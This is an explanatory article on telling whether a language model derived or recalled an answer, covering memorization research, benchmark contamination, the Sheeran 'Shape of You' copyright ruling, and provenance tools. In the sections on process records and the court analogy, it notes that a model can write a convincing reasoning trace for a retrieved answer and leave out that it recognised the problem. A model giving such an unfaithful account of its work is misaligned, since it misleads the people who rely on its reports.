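# Process records as evidence that a model derived an answer instead of recalling it

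## The ways a model can reach a correct answer

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes text in small pieces, predicting each piece from the text before it. People use these models to answer factual questions, write software and prove theorems, and the answers are often correct. But a correct answer does not show whether the model worked it out or reproduced something a person had already written.

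Suppose someone asks a model for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answers 95. The model could have copied the answer from a web page it opened during the task, or from a table the user pasted in with the question. It could have recalled the answer because "36 + 59 = 95" appeared in its training text. It could have assembled the answer from partial knowledge, by combining a rough estimate that the sum is in the nineties with the fact that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. Or it could have derived the answer by the method children learn in school, adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

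The sum comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which traced the computation inside one of the company's Claude models. The model computed a rough estimate and an exact last digit in parallel, then combined them to get 95. Someone who saw only the answer could not have known this.

A model retrieves an answer when it reproduces one that already exists, whether by looking it up or recalling it. It derives an answer when it works through steps that would also solve altered versions of the problem. For example, a model that adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 can add 47 and 38 the same way, but a memorized answer to 36 + 59 wouldn't help it with any other sum.

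A model can also assemble an answer from many small rules, which is harder to classify as recall or derivation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four openly available models doing simple arithmetic and found that they used a large collection of such rules rather than a stored table of sums or a general algorithm. When one model computes 226 − 68, for example, a single unit activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range slightly more likely as the answer. Other units respond to other patterns, and their combined effects produce 158. These rules can apply to sums the model has never seen, so they go beyond recall, but they don't form a procedure that works for every sum. Whether this counts as derivation depends on how far someone can change the problem before the answers become wrong.

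Assembly can also be closer to recall. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about how language models work, describes research in which models pieced together memories of partly overlapping training passages. Such an answer might contain nothing new even if it doesn't match any single source.

### Weights and the context window

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Before training, a program cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token, and the program adjusts the weights that contributed to each wrong prediction. After training on enough fairy tales, the network predicts "time" as the most likely token to follow "once upon a".

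Everything the model keeps from training is in its weights. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, an essay on copyright and AI, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) explain that a single weight can contribute to many unrelated concepts, and that no index connects a stored text to a place in the network. Nobody can read a list of what a model has memorized from its weights. However, text that first appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date after which no data entered its training, cannot be in the weights.

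The context window is the text a model can read while it writes: the user's question, any accompanying documents, the results of searches and other tools, and whatever the model has written so far. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares machine memory with human memory, treats the context window as the model's working memory. A model can copy text from its context window without having learned that text in training. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prompt that supplies a passage and asks the model to repeat it. A capable model will repeat a famous passage and a freshly written one equally well, so repeating the famous one is not evidence that the model recalled it.

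An answer's source is easier to trace if it was in the context window than if it was in the training data. A company can log everything that enters the context window in a session. To find out what could have entered the weights, an investigator has to search a training set that may run to trillions of tokens, which is possible only if the developer kept it and grants access.

### Memorization and generalization

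Memorization means storing specific training content in a model's weights in a form that can influence or reappear in the model's output. Generalization is the ability to find regularities in the training data and apply them to unseen data. Both rely on patterns in the same weights, ranging from very abstract to very specific, rather than on separate faculties.

Cooper and Grimmelmann give examples from both ends of the range between generalization and memorization. A model may learn that every frame of a certain video format is 3,840 pixels wide, which is a general fact about the format. It may also learn that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, and a model that learns enough patterns of this kind has memorized the novel. Many cases fall in between. In one of their examples, generated pictures show Darth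 Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is recognizable from the films, but the scene is new, and Cooper and Grimmelmann count the pictures as generalization.

Often a model must apply a rule and recall a fact at the same time. To write "he jumped the fence and went home", it can use a rule to turn "jump" into "jumped", but it has to store the fact that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026), the source of these verbs, turns this into a small mathematical problem. Each training example is a list of numbers with a label, either +1 or −1. A coin toss sets the label with probability ε, and a fixed rule sets it otherwise. The learner sees the examples and their labels but never finds out which labels came from the coin. It is then tested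 on returning the coin-toss labels of examples it has seen and on applying the rule to examples it has not.

Reasoning can't predict the result of a coin toss, so a learner that does better than guessing on labels assigned that way must have stored them. When a familiar example follows the rule, the learner could have reached the correct label by applying the rule, by recalling the stored label, or by some mixture of the two, and the label itself doesn't show which. Most questions that people ask language models are of this second kind.

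The mix of reasoning and recall that a model uses depends on how many similar problems it has seen. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical models, one that has seen three mathematics word problems of a certain type and another that has seen ten thousand. The first may still need several steps of real reasoning to solve the next problem, while the second may use something closer to muscle memory, even though that exact problem was never in its training data.

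### What counts as memorized

Measuring memorization requires a stricter definition than "storage of specific content", and one common definition concerns exact wording. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains a passage of *k* tokens followed directly by the string, and the model produces the string when it is given only that passage and always picks the most likely next token. In the paper's example, the training data contains the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

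The weakness of this definition is that some text is easy to guess. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give the example of the prompt "The murder was committed by", which a model may well complete with "John Doe". The full sentence might be in the training data, but John Doe is such a common placeholder name that the model could have produced it without having been trained on that sentence.

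Counterfactual memorization deals with this by comparing models that trained on a text with models that did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the score of a text *x* as a difference:

mem(*x*) = average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x* − average accuracy on *x* of models trained without *x*

Accuracy here is the share of a text's tokens that a model predicts correctly given the preceding ones. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a recipe for Chinese pork and vegetable soup scored about 0.58, meaning that training on the recipe raised accuracy by about 58 percentage points. A notice about one company's new stock options scored about 0.04. Models could predict it almost as well without having seen it, because the same website had published near-identical notices about other companies. The comparison takes a lot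 of computation. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each collection of text, and Tiwari and colleagues consider the method impractical for large commercial models.

The two definitions give different results for widely copied text. If a proof appears on a thousand web pages, a model may reproduce it word for word, yet removing one page from the training data would hardly affect the model's predictions, so each copy would have a low counterfactual score. These low scores don't show that the model derived the proof. Testing that would require training a model without any of the copies. Both definitions also apply to strings of text, but the important part of a proof is usually an idea. A model could store the idea and write it up in new words and notation, and a test for exact wording would miss it.

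Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish memorization from regurgitation, which is when a model outputs an exact or near-exact copy of training data. They call it extraction when a user causes this on purpose. They describe regurgitation as a symptom of memorization, which happens during training and may never lead to regurgitation. They compare this to Google Books, which shows searchers only snippets and permanently withholds some pages, even though its database contains complete scans of the books.

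A small change of prompt can determine whether a language model reproduces memorized text. According to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the early model GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi, but the same model produced 799 digits when the prompt was "pi is 3.14159". An investigator who had tried only the shorter prompt would have badly underestimated how many digits the model had stored.

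A match with training text can also mislead, since the model may have produced the text without memorizing it, as in the John Doe case. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a match as evidence of memorization only if the model was more likely to produce that text than comparable text it had never seen. They also point out that a text can pass this test and still be so improbable that no realistic number of attempts would produce it. A model's failure to produce a text is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

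### Who needs to know the difference

Readers of benchmark scores need to know whether a model derived its answers or recalled them. A benchmark is a set of test questions that developers use to compare models, and its scores are contaminated when the questions or their answers appear in a model's training data or search results. Outsiders often can't check for this. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that write software, observes that publications often leave out key information about training data for commercial or privacy reasons. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that evaluations which do not separate memorization from generalization may overstate what a system can safely do once people rely on it. For example, a model that has memorized medical exam questions may do worse with real patients, who rarely match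 the ones in the questions.

People who give credit for discoveries need to know whether a model's argument is new. A model that solves an open problem with a new argument has made a discovery. If it instead reproduces an argument from a forgotten paper, the find may still be valuable, but most of the credit belongs to the paper's author.

For people who license code, the concern is legal. Open-source licences commonly attach conditions to copying, such as naming the original author, and a company that ships code written by a model needs to know whether those conditions apply. Two programmers can write the same few lines without seeing each other's work, and copyright law recognizes this as a defence called independent creation. How closely the code matches the original matters much more for a copyright claim than for a benchmark, where remembering an answer in any wording spoils the score.

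### Three kinds of evidence

Data provenance, memorization audits and process records can all help settle whether a model derived an answer or recalled it. Data provenance is the documented origin and handling of the data a model was trained on or received during a task, and it bears on whether the answer was available to retrieve. A memorization audit tests whether the model has stored particular content. A process record is anything kept from the making of the answer, including drafts, saved versions, session recordings, logs of searches and other tool calls, and the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers should judge reasoning by visible intermediate steps of this sort, because a model can also reach a correct final answer through memorization. Process records also have the advantage of concerning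 the particular answer in dispute, whereas an audit concerns what the model has stored in general. Their weakness is faithfulness, the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what produced the answer, because a model that has retrieved a result can still write a convincing derivation of it.

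## How a court decides that a song was not copied

A finished song, like a correct answer, doesn't show how its author arrived at it. Courts have to find out, because copyright infringement requires copying and independent creation is a defence. *Independent Creation in a World of AI* (Asay, 2020) gives the extreme example of a person who wrote the Harry Potter books with no knowledge of J.K. Rowling's. That person would own a copyright in their version, and neither author could sue the other.

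Judges often infer copying from a very close match between two works, so Asay considers the defence of independent creation largely illusory in many contexts. An accused writer who relies on it needs evidence of how the work was made. The writers of Ed Sheeran's "Shape of You" had such evidence because they wrote the song in a studio whose software saved timed files. The English High Court went through those files almost minute by minute. Most of what follows comes from Zacaroli's judgment in *Sheeran & Ors v Chokri & Ors* (2022).

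### The legal test

An English judge begins by noting what the two works share and how they differ, then decides whether the shared features are more likely to come from copying or from coincidence. At this stage the judge may disregard features that are commonplace, unoriginal or just general ideas. Musicologists can testify about how common a melody or rhythm is, but they don't decide whether anyone copied it.

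The court next considers access, meaning the accused's exposure to the earlier work. The lawyers in Sheeran's case disagreed about whether an accuser must prove access or only the possibility of access. Zacaroli thought the weight of authority favoured proof of access, though he added that the question did not affect the outcome of the case. He held that the mere presence of a song online could not be enough, since people upload tens of thousands of songs to the internet every day. Limited evidence of access may be enough if the earlier work is intricate and the later one is very close to it, but the accuser needs more if the earlier work is simple and uses common elements.

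Similarity and access together can shift the evidential burden, which is the task of producing evidence on a particular point, to the accused. The accused then has to produce evidence that they did not copy deliberately. The legal burden, which is the task of persuading the court by the end of the trial, stays with the accuser.

The accused can then try to show independent creation with drafts, recordings, witnesses and other possible sources for the shared material. In practice they offer all this from the start, since they can't know whether the burden will shift. If the court finds copying, the accuser must still show that the part taken was substantial, meaning that it expresses its author's own intellectual creation. Bosher stresses in *Sheeran succeeds in 'Shape of You' music copyright infringement claim*, a commentary on the judgment, that similarity is only the starting point of this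 inquiry.

US law uses much the same elements but allows similarity to make up for missing evidence of access. Asay quotes the leading statement of this rule, from the 1946 case Arnstein v Porter. An accuser with no evidence of access can succeed if the similarities are so striking that they rule out both authors having reached the same result independently. An English court can accept weaker evidence of access when two works are very similar, but Zacaroli did not suggest that it could do without any.

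Zacaroli decided the facts himself and published his reasons, whereas in the US a jury usually decides the question and does not explain its verdict. The English judgment is therefore much more useful for learning how to weigh process records.

### The session that produced "Shape of You"

Sheeran wrote "Shape of You" with Steven McCutcheon and John McDaid, and it became the world's best-selling digital song of 2017. Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue claimed that Sheeran had taken the hook from their song "Oh Why", which came out in March 2015. In that hook, Chokri repeatedly sings "Oh why" to a rising four-note scale. In "Shape of You", Sheeran sings "Oh I" to the same scale, and the words sound almost identical.

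Sheeran and his co-writers went to court in 2018, seeking a declaration that they had not infringed, after Chokri's side asked for a songwriting credit and the society that collects royalties for public performances suspended payments for the song. By the end of the co-writers' cross-examination, Chokri's lawyers had made clear that they accused only Sheeran of copying. This helped Sheeran, because McCutcheon and McDaid could then support his account without being accused themselves.

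The three men met at McCutcheon's studio at about 11 a.m. on 12 October 2016. McCutcheon improvised a four-bar marimba part and looped it while Sheeran sang scraps of melody and words over it and the other two responded with ideas. Both sides agreed on the order of the surviving recordings from that day.

| Time | Recording |
|---|---|
| 11:42 | First save of the project in Logic, a recording program |
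| 11:46 | Voice note on McDaid's phone, in which Sheeran sings "I'm in love with your body" and then "heya, heya, heya, heya" |
| 11:48 | Transfer of the marimba part to a second program, Pro Tools |
| 12:23 | First of several takes of the chorus |
| 12:29 | First recording of "Oh I, Oh I, Oh I, Oh I" |
| 14:10 and 14:11 | Voice notes of another vocal idea, which came to nothing |
| 18:25 | Complete demo of the song |

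The finished song couldn't settle the dispute, because it would resemble "Oh Why" no matter where Sheeran had got the phrase. The "heya" version was more informative because it pointed to another source. Sheeran sang "heya" to the notes later used for "Oh I", and the word is close to "heyo", a chant in the 1996 hit "No Diggity", whose melody revolves around the same four notes. Sheeran knew that song well, having recorded a live version in 2013, and both he and McCutcheon remembered discussing it during the session. Zacaroli concluded that the phrase had probably evolved from "No Diggity" through "heya" to "Oh I". The change to "Oh I" also made sense because it leads into the next line, "I'm in love with your body".

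Chokri's lawyers explained the same voice note differently. Just before singing, Sheeran says that something "might be a bit close to the bone". The lawyers suggested that he had already sung "Oh I", realized that it risked infringing "Oh Why", and switched to "heya" to avoid trouble. Zacaroli thought this made little sense. Sheeran would have had to abandon the risky version and then return to it 40 minutes later. He would also have warned his co-writers about a legal risk without naming the song, and neither would have asked which song he meant.

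Sheeran's account did not fit the recording perfectly either. He testified that he had changed the phrase because it was too close to "No Diggity", yet on the voice note he makes the remark first and sings "heya" afterwards. Zacaroli accepted that Sheeran might have confused the order of events. Nobody mentions "No Diggity" on the recording, so the draft's connection to that song depends on the two men's memories, Sheeran's history with the song and the likeness between the chants. The draft was strong evidence only because other evidence connected it to a source.

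Later versions also supported Sheeran's case. The 18:25 demo has many vocal takes layered like a choir, with no clear lead melody, and Zacaroli thought it sounded very different from the hook of "Oh Why". Over the following days Sheeran tried replacing the phrase with an acoustic guitar and then a saxophone-like sound. He went back to singing it on 24 October, and the final version, a single melody with harmonies an octave above and below, dates from 8 November. Chokri's lawyers called this a "full circle", arguing that Sheeran had started with something close to "Oh Why", moved away from it and then returned. Zacaroli saw ordinary experimentation, since someone trying to disguise a stolen hook would have been unlikely to finish by making the likeness stronger.

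Zacaroli also rejected the argument that the song was written too quickly to be original. People who had worked with Sheeran confirmed that he often writes very quickly, and the disputed phrase was so simple that writing it quickly was little evidence of copying.

The evidence of access was weak. Radio stations had played "Oh Why" twice, late at night, and after more than two years it had 12,914 views on YouTube. Chokri had performed it at two venues that held no more than about 200 people each. His side argued that the song could have reached Sheeran through several mutual acquaintances. One was the late Jamal Edwards, a friend of both men. Chokri had sent him the record that included the song, but Edwards never replied in a way that suggested he had listened to it, and he said in a written statement that he had not shared it with Sheeran. Zacaroli called the possibility that the song had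 reached Sheeran "at best speculative".

Zacaroli found that Sheeran had not heard "Oh Why" and had not copied it. He did not need the burden of proof to decide this, but he addressed it for completeness. He found that the evidence of similarity and access was too weak to shift the evidential burden to Sheeran's side, and that they would have met the burden if it had shifted. The second finding suggests that evidence of how a song was written can defeat an accusation of deliberate copying even when the burden has shifted. But Zacaroli had already decided that Sheeran had never heard the song, so it is hard to know how much the studio files would have helped Sheeran against good evidence that he had.

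### Gaps in the studio's record

Only three voice notes survive from the session, and together they last 47 seconds. Others certainly existed, because extracts from them appear in a video that the *New York Times* made about the song in 2017. McDaid had compiled material for that video into nine audio files, which the court received, but most of the originals no longer existed. He said that he often deletes voice notes he doesn't need. Chokri's lawyers at first called this suspicious but later dropped the suggestion, though they maintained that the missing notes should count against Sheeran's side if the burden shifted.

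The recordings also start late. The writers had been together since about 11:00, but the first timed recording of singing is from 11:46, so Zacaroli had to rely on their memories for the start of the process. The studio files could not show whether Sheeran had arrived with the phrase already in his head, as Chokri's side alleged. The best evidence on that point came from two record executives who were not at the session but heard the demo that evening. Both recalled that Sheeran presented it as a song for another artist and was reluctant to record it himself, which would be odd if he had come to the studio with a stolen hook for his own album.

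The documentary *Songwriter*, made by Sheeran's cousin Murray Cummings, gave the opposite impression. In it, Sheeran talks in a car on 1 September 2016 about a song idea, and the film then cuts to a later mixing session for "Shape of You", as if that were the song. The unedited footage showed that he had been describing a different idea, based on the phrase "boys don't cry". Zacaroli attributed the cut to artistic licence. Without the unedited footage, the film would have been evidence that Sheeran had thought of the song six weeks before the writing session.

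A recording engineer had named some of the studio's sound files "Oh Why", and no one suggested that Sheeran had seen the names. Chokri's side presented them as one of three "fingerprints" of his work. But "Oh I" and "Oh why" sound the same when sung to repeated notes, so the names were evidence of what the engineer thought he heard.

The court never established who suggested changing "heya" to "Oh I" in the song. Sheeran remembered McCutcheon suggesting it, but McCutcheon had no memory of doing so. Zacaroli didn't need to decide who was responsible, and said that if he had, whichever side carried the evidential burden would have failed to meet it. He did not find the gap suspicious, because three people had been exchanging ideas more than five years earlier with no reason to think anyone would ever ask who suggested what. He was also untroubled by inconsistencies between the writers' testimony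 and their old promotional interviews, and gave the interviews less weight.

### Subconscious copying

A songwriter can copy a tune unknowingly after forgetting that they heard it. When asked in court, Sheeran said he couldn't rule out having once heard "Oh Why". An honest denial is much weaker evidence against unknowing copying than against deliberate copying, which the songwriter would probably remember.

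The leading English case is Francis Day & Hunter v Bron (1963), in which the publishers of a 1920s song sued over a newer one with a similar opening. The Court of Appeal accepted that a person can infringe copyright without intending to, but only if the accuser proves that the person was familiar with the earlier work and that it caused the resemblance. The evidential burden doesn't shift as it does for deliberate copying. Instead, the judge weighs everything together:

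- how familiar the composer was with the earlier work
- how likely that work was to stick in someone's memory
- how similar the two works are
- how likely it is that the similarity arose by coincidence
- what else influenced the composer
- the quality of the composer's own evidence about whether the earlier work was in their mind

The composer's testimony counts, then, but a judge can believe every word of it and still find copying.

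In Bright Tunes Music v Harrisongs Music (1976), a federal court in New York held George Harrison liable for copying "He's So Fine", the Chiffons' 1963 US number one, in his song "My Sweet Lord". The judge, Richard Owen, did not believe that Harrison had copied deliberately. He imagined Harrison trying one musical possibility after another until he found one that pleased him, without realizing that it came from a song he already knew. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1983.

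Drafts are good evidence against deliberate copying, because a person transcribing another song has no need to experiment. They are weaker evidence against subconscious copying, because a writer who is really experimenting can still arrive at a remembered tune. If someone had recorded Harrison's writing sessions, the tapes might have shown much the same false starts, changes and gradual improvement as the record of "Shape of You". Drafts can also reveal another source, as "heya" did. When they don't, the question is largely whether the writer knew the earlier song. Harrison had every opportunity to hear a famous hit, while Sheeran would have had to come across a song that hardly anyone had played.

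Soon after Sheeran wrote "Strip That Down" with McCutcheon in October 2016, he learned that it resembled Shaggy's "It Wasn't Me". Their side treated the resemblance as subconscious copying, took a musicologist's advice and got permission before the song came out. Chokri's lawyers argued that the copying had been deliberate, but Zacaroli thought the episode showed that Sheeran was open about his sources.

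### "Dancing With a Stranger" and a case without access

In a current US copyright case, the accuser relies on similarity alone. The company Sound and Color sued the singers Sam Smith and Normani in 2022, claiming that they took the hook of their 2019 hit "Dancing With a Stranger" from "Dancing With Strangers", a 2015 song by Jordan Vincent and others. A judge dismissed the case in 2023, and a federal appeals court revived it in 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Sound and Color, LLC v. Samuel Smith* (2025), a law firm's summary of the appeals court's decision, explains that copyright might protect the hook as a distinctive selection and arrangement of elements, even though it does not protect the elements individually.

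The lawsuit then turned to whether there had been any copying. Sound and Color originally claimed that the older song was widely available, with more than 500,000 streams before Smith and the other writers created theirs. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Sam Smith and Normani move to end 'Dancing With a Stranger' copyright suit*, the defendants say that bots generated those streams. Sound and Color has since withdrawn its claims about access, so it must now prove striking similarity.

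The *Joint Brief re: Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out both sides' arguments about the defendants' request that the judge end the case without a trial. The defendants argue that Sound and Color must show it is "virtually impossible" that the songs came to resemble each other without copying. They say the two songs share little beyond some ordinary pitches and rhythms and a four-word phrase that had appeared in more than fifteen earlier songs. Sound and Color replies that its experts consider the hooks virtually identical. It also says that the producer Tor Hermansen, one of the defendants' co-writers, listened to both hooks while being questioned under oath and could not identify any difference.

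Sound and Color also disputes the claim of independent creation by pointing to Smith's 2014 song "Stay With Me", which resembled Tom Petty's "I Won't Back Down". Petty received a writing credit in a settlement. When lawyers asked how the resemblance had come about, Smith answered that there were "only so many notes on a piano". The defendants call the comparison outlandish and say that an old settlement proves nothing about this song.

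English courts also admit this kind of evidence, because one resemblance may be a coincidence but four probably aren't. Chokri's lawyers tried to use it against Sheeran, citing among other things a settlement over his song "Photograph" that included a $5.4 million payment. Zacaroli did not accept that the payment was an admission of deliberate copying. He noted that a US jury could have found against Sheeran for subconscious copying alone, so there were sound commercial reasons to settle.

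At a hearing on 11 September 2026, Judge Wesley Hsu said that he did not agree with the conclusions of Sound and Color's experts in the Smith case, but that the decision was not his to make (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Sam Smith and Normani's 'Dancing with a Stranger' Copyright Fight*). He then refused to end the case, finding that striking similarity and independent creation were both still open questions for a trial. *Sam Smith copyright breach lawsuit heads to trial* (The News International, 2026) adds that the defendants' claim to have written the song without access to the earlier one made no difference at this stage.

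Sound and Color no longer offers any evidence of access, whereas Chokri had some. Under the English approach that would probably be a serious weakness, at least for a simple hook. In the US, the accuser has to show a stronger similarity to make up for it, and a jury may still decide that the hooks are too alike for coincidence. Evidence of independent creation helps the accused in either country, but in the US it may not prevent a trial.

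### Where the analogy to models fails

Copyright protects an author's particular expression of an idea, but anyone can use the idea itself. In July 2026 a Florida judge dismissed a poet's $25 million lawsuit against Taylor Swift partly because the poems' generic ideas and metaphors were not protected expression, according to Law360's *Taylor Swift Sends Poet's $25M IP Suit To The Dismissed Dept*. Asay describes how software companies use the same rule. A company can lawfully and deliberately copy the ideas behind a competitor's program by working them out and having its own engineers implement them in new code.

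A model could likewise take the key step of a proof from an old paper and reword it. The result might well not infringe copyright, but the model would not have derived the step. Asay observes that when courts appear to accept a human author's claim of independent creation, the real reason is often that the shared elements were never protectable. Those judgments provide little evidence of how anyone worked. Zacaroli's judgment is more useful here because he found as a fact that Sheeran had not copied, and dealt only briefly with what the law protects.

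Access is also harder to rule out for a model than for a songwriter. Sheeran could plausibly say that he had never heard an obscure song, and the court could test this by looking at view counts, emails and friendships. A large language model has been trained on far more works than any songwriter has heard. Zacaroli refused to treat an upload as access, but developers collect training text from the web in bulk, so an obscure page may be in a training set even if almost nobody has visited it. Low popularity is therefore much weaker evidence against access for a model than it was for Sheeran. Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, argues that training probably exceeds the human limits on which copyright's rules about reading and listening rest. He is writing about whether developers may use protected works without permission, but the observation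 applies equally to evidence.

Nobody has a list of every song that Sheeran ever heard, but an investigator who can search a model's training data could sometimes settle the question of access much more firmly than a court can. A match wouldn't prove that the model had memorized the text, just as a song playing in a room doesn't prove that a songwriter noticed it.

Asay thinks AI will make independent creation a more believable defence. The defence has rarely mattered because two people are very unlikely to write the same long passage by chance. But people who give similar prompts to similar AI systems may well get similar results, especially when those systems can produce thousands or millions of works. If two news organizations ask for a short report on the same football match, the reports could match without either organization copying the other. This is a good argument about the people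 who use AI, and a reason to hesitate before treating a resemblance between two AI outputs as proof that one came from the other.

The defence of independent creation is less helpful for deciding whether a model derived an answer. Two models trained on the same web pages can be independent of each other while both depend on those pages. If they give the same unusual proof, they may both have worked it out, or they may both have learned it from the same source. Asay acknowledges that the defence would be difficult to argue when an AI system's output mimics creative elements of the works it trained on, since the output is in some sense derived from them.

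The comparison is weakest for testimony. Sheeran spent nearly two days under cross-examination, and the judge could compare his answers with the recordings and with what his co-writers remembered. Harrison knew what he had consciously intended, though that wasn't enough to clear him. A model that is asked afterwards where an answer came from only generates more text. It has no memory of reading particular documents during training, so even a detailed and confident account may be a guess.

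A reasoning trace is closer to McDaid's voice notes than to testimony, because the model produces it while working on the problem. But the phone recorded whatever Sheeran sang, including the "heya" he later discarded, whereas a model writes its own trace and can leave out that it recognized the problem.

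## Find out whether the answer was available: data provenance

An investigator also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own account of its work. They can start by checking whether the model could have found the answer in its training data, its prompt or its search results. Courts similarly ask whether a songwriter accused of copying had access to the earlier song.

Finding the answer in the data shows only that the model could have retrieved it. If the investigator finds nothing, the result is only as reliable as the search. A search for a proof's exact wording can rule out copies but not translations, paraphrases or another paper with the same idea. Other methods can rule out more, but they are harder to carry out.

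### Searching the training data

Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the data used to train its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that compares an OLMo model's answers with all of that data. For one of the models, the data consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

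OLMoTrace uses infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections. Infini-gram indexes every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For each token of the model's answer, OLMoTrace finds where the text starting at that token would fall in the sorted list. It then compares that text with the entries just before and after, which share the longest opening with it, to find the longest passage starting at that token that appears word for word in the training data. It discards passages contained in longer ones and keeps those that are long and made of uncommon words. For answers averaging 458 tokens, this took about 4.5 seconds.

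In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. One step was to count the ways of choosing 4 things from 10:

10! / (4! × (10 − 4)!) = 210

OLMoTrace found this calculation word for word in the training data, so the model could have recalled it. But many students would write this textbook calculation the same way, and the match is very weak evidence about how the model solved the rest of the problem. Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that a matching document caused the output.

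A search for exact wording can fail if someone changes a few names. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool worked well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. In snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer came first. OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Changing mathematical notation would cause the same problem.

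Investigators who can't get the training data sometimes search the web instead. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. It flagged 13.8% of them because the search results contained both the correct answer and much of the question's wording. More of the questions may be online, since the check covered only excerpts from the top five results. However, a particular model may not have trained on the pages a search finds.

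### Influence functions

Measuring counterfactual memorization means training models with and without a text, which is impractical for large ones. Influence functions estimate a document's effect without any retraining, by calculating how the answer's probability would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. For a document *x*, the formula is:

influence(*x*) = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*x*)

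Here *L*(*x*) is the model's prediction error on the document, and ∇*L*(*x*) describes how that error changes with each of the model's weights. *H* describes how the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change, which determines how far the weights would move if the document counted for more. ∇*f* describes how the log-probability of the answer changes with each weight. A score of 1 means the document raised this log-probability by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely. *H* is too large to calculate exactly for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it.

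Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They scored 5 million passages from the training data, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions included one about the name and height of the world's tallest mountain. The reasoning questions were simple math problems of kinds the model usually got right. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line between two points.

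The answer appeared in the 500 most influential passages for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Some of these passages were in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese, where an English text search would have missed them. For the reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the top 500 only twice with the smaller model, pieced together from separate passages, and never with the larger one. Missing data doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they found the answer to at least one step in a passage ranked outside the top 500.

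The passages that did rank highly often explained how to do the calculation. A formula or code for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A passage that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Different factual questions mostly depended on different passages. This is good evidence that the models were deriving the slopes.

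But the passages were only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and point out that the highly ranked passages were clearly relevant. Their analysis also left out the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The questions were school mathematics, and a model that can derive a slope might still recall a research proof. Ruis and colleagues accept that models sometimes retrieve answers that appear often enough in their training data.

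The method is less reliable for a dispute over a single answer. For one of the reasoning questions, the highest-scoring passage was unrelated to it. Scoring a model's entire training data for one question would also take about as much computation as the original training. Only someone with both the weights and the data could attempt it, which usually means the developer.

*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) provides evidence from a different kind of experiment that models can learn reusable procedures from their training data. Training models on particular types of sequence generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills. The experiment didn't investigate where a large language model gets a given answer.

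### Training cutoffs

If an answer first appeared after a model's training cutoff, the training data can't contain it in any wording, whereas a text search of the data can miss a reworded copy. Anyone can apply the cutoff test, because it needs only those two dates. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that RealMath, a benchmark of research mathematics, uses only questions posted after the cutoffs of the models it tests.

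Either date can be wrong. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues note in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) that a model's stated cutoff can differ from its effective one. Developers train models in stages, and material from a later stage may be newer than the main body of text. Some training material may never have been public. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes OpenAI as stating that it trained o3 and o4-mini partly on information that users provide. If someone pasted an unpublished proof into a chat, a later model could therefore be trained on it before a journal published it.

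The answer's date is hard to establish because a result may appear in lecture slides, a forum post or a note on a homepage years before formal publication. If the model can search the web while it works, its training cutoff no longer matters.

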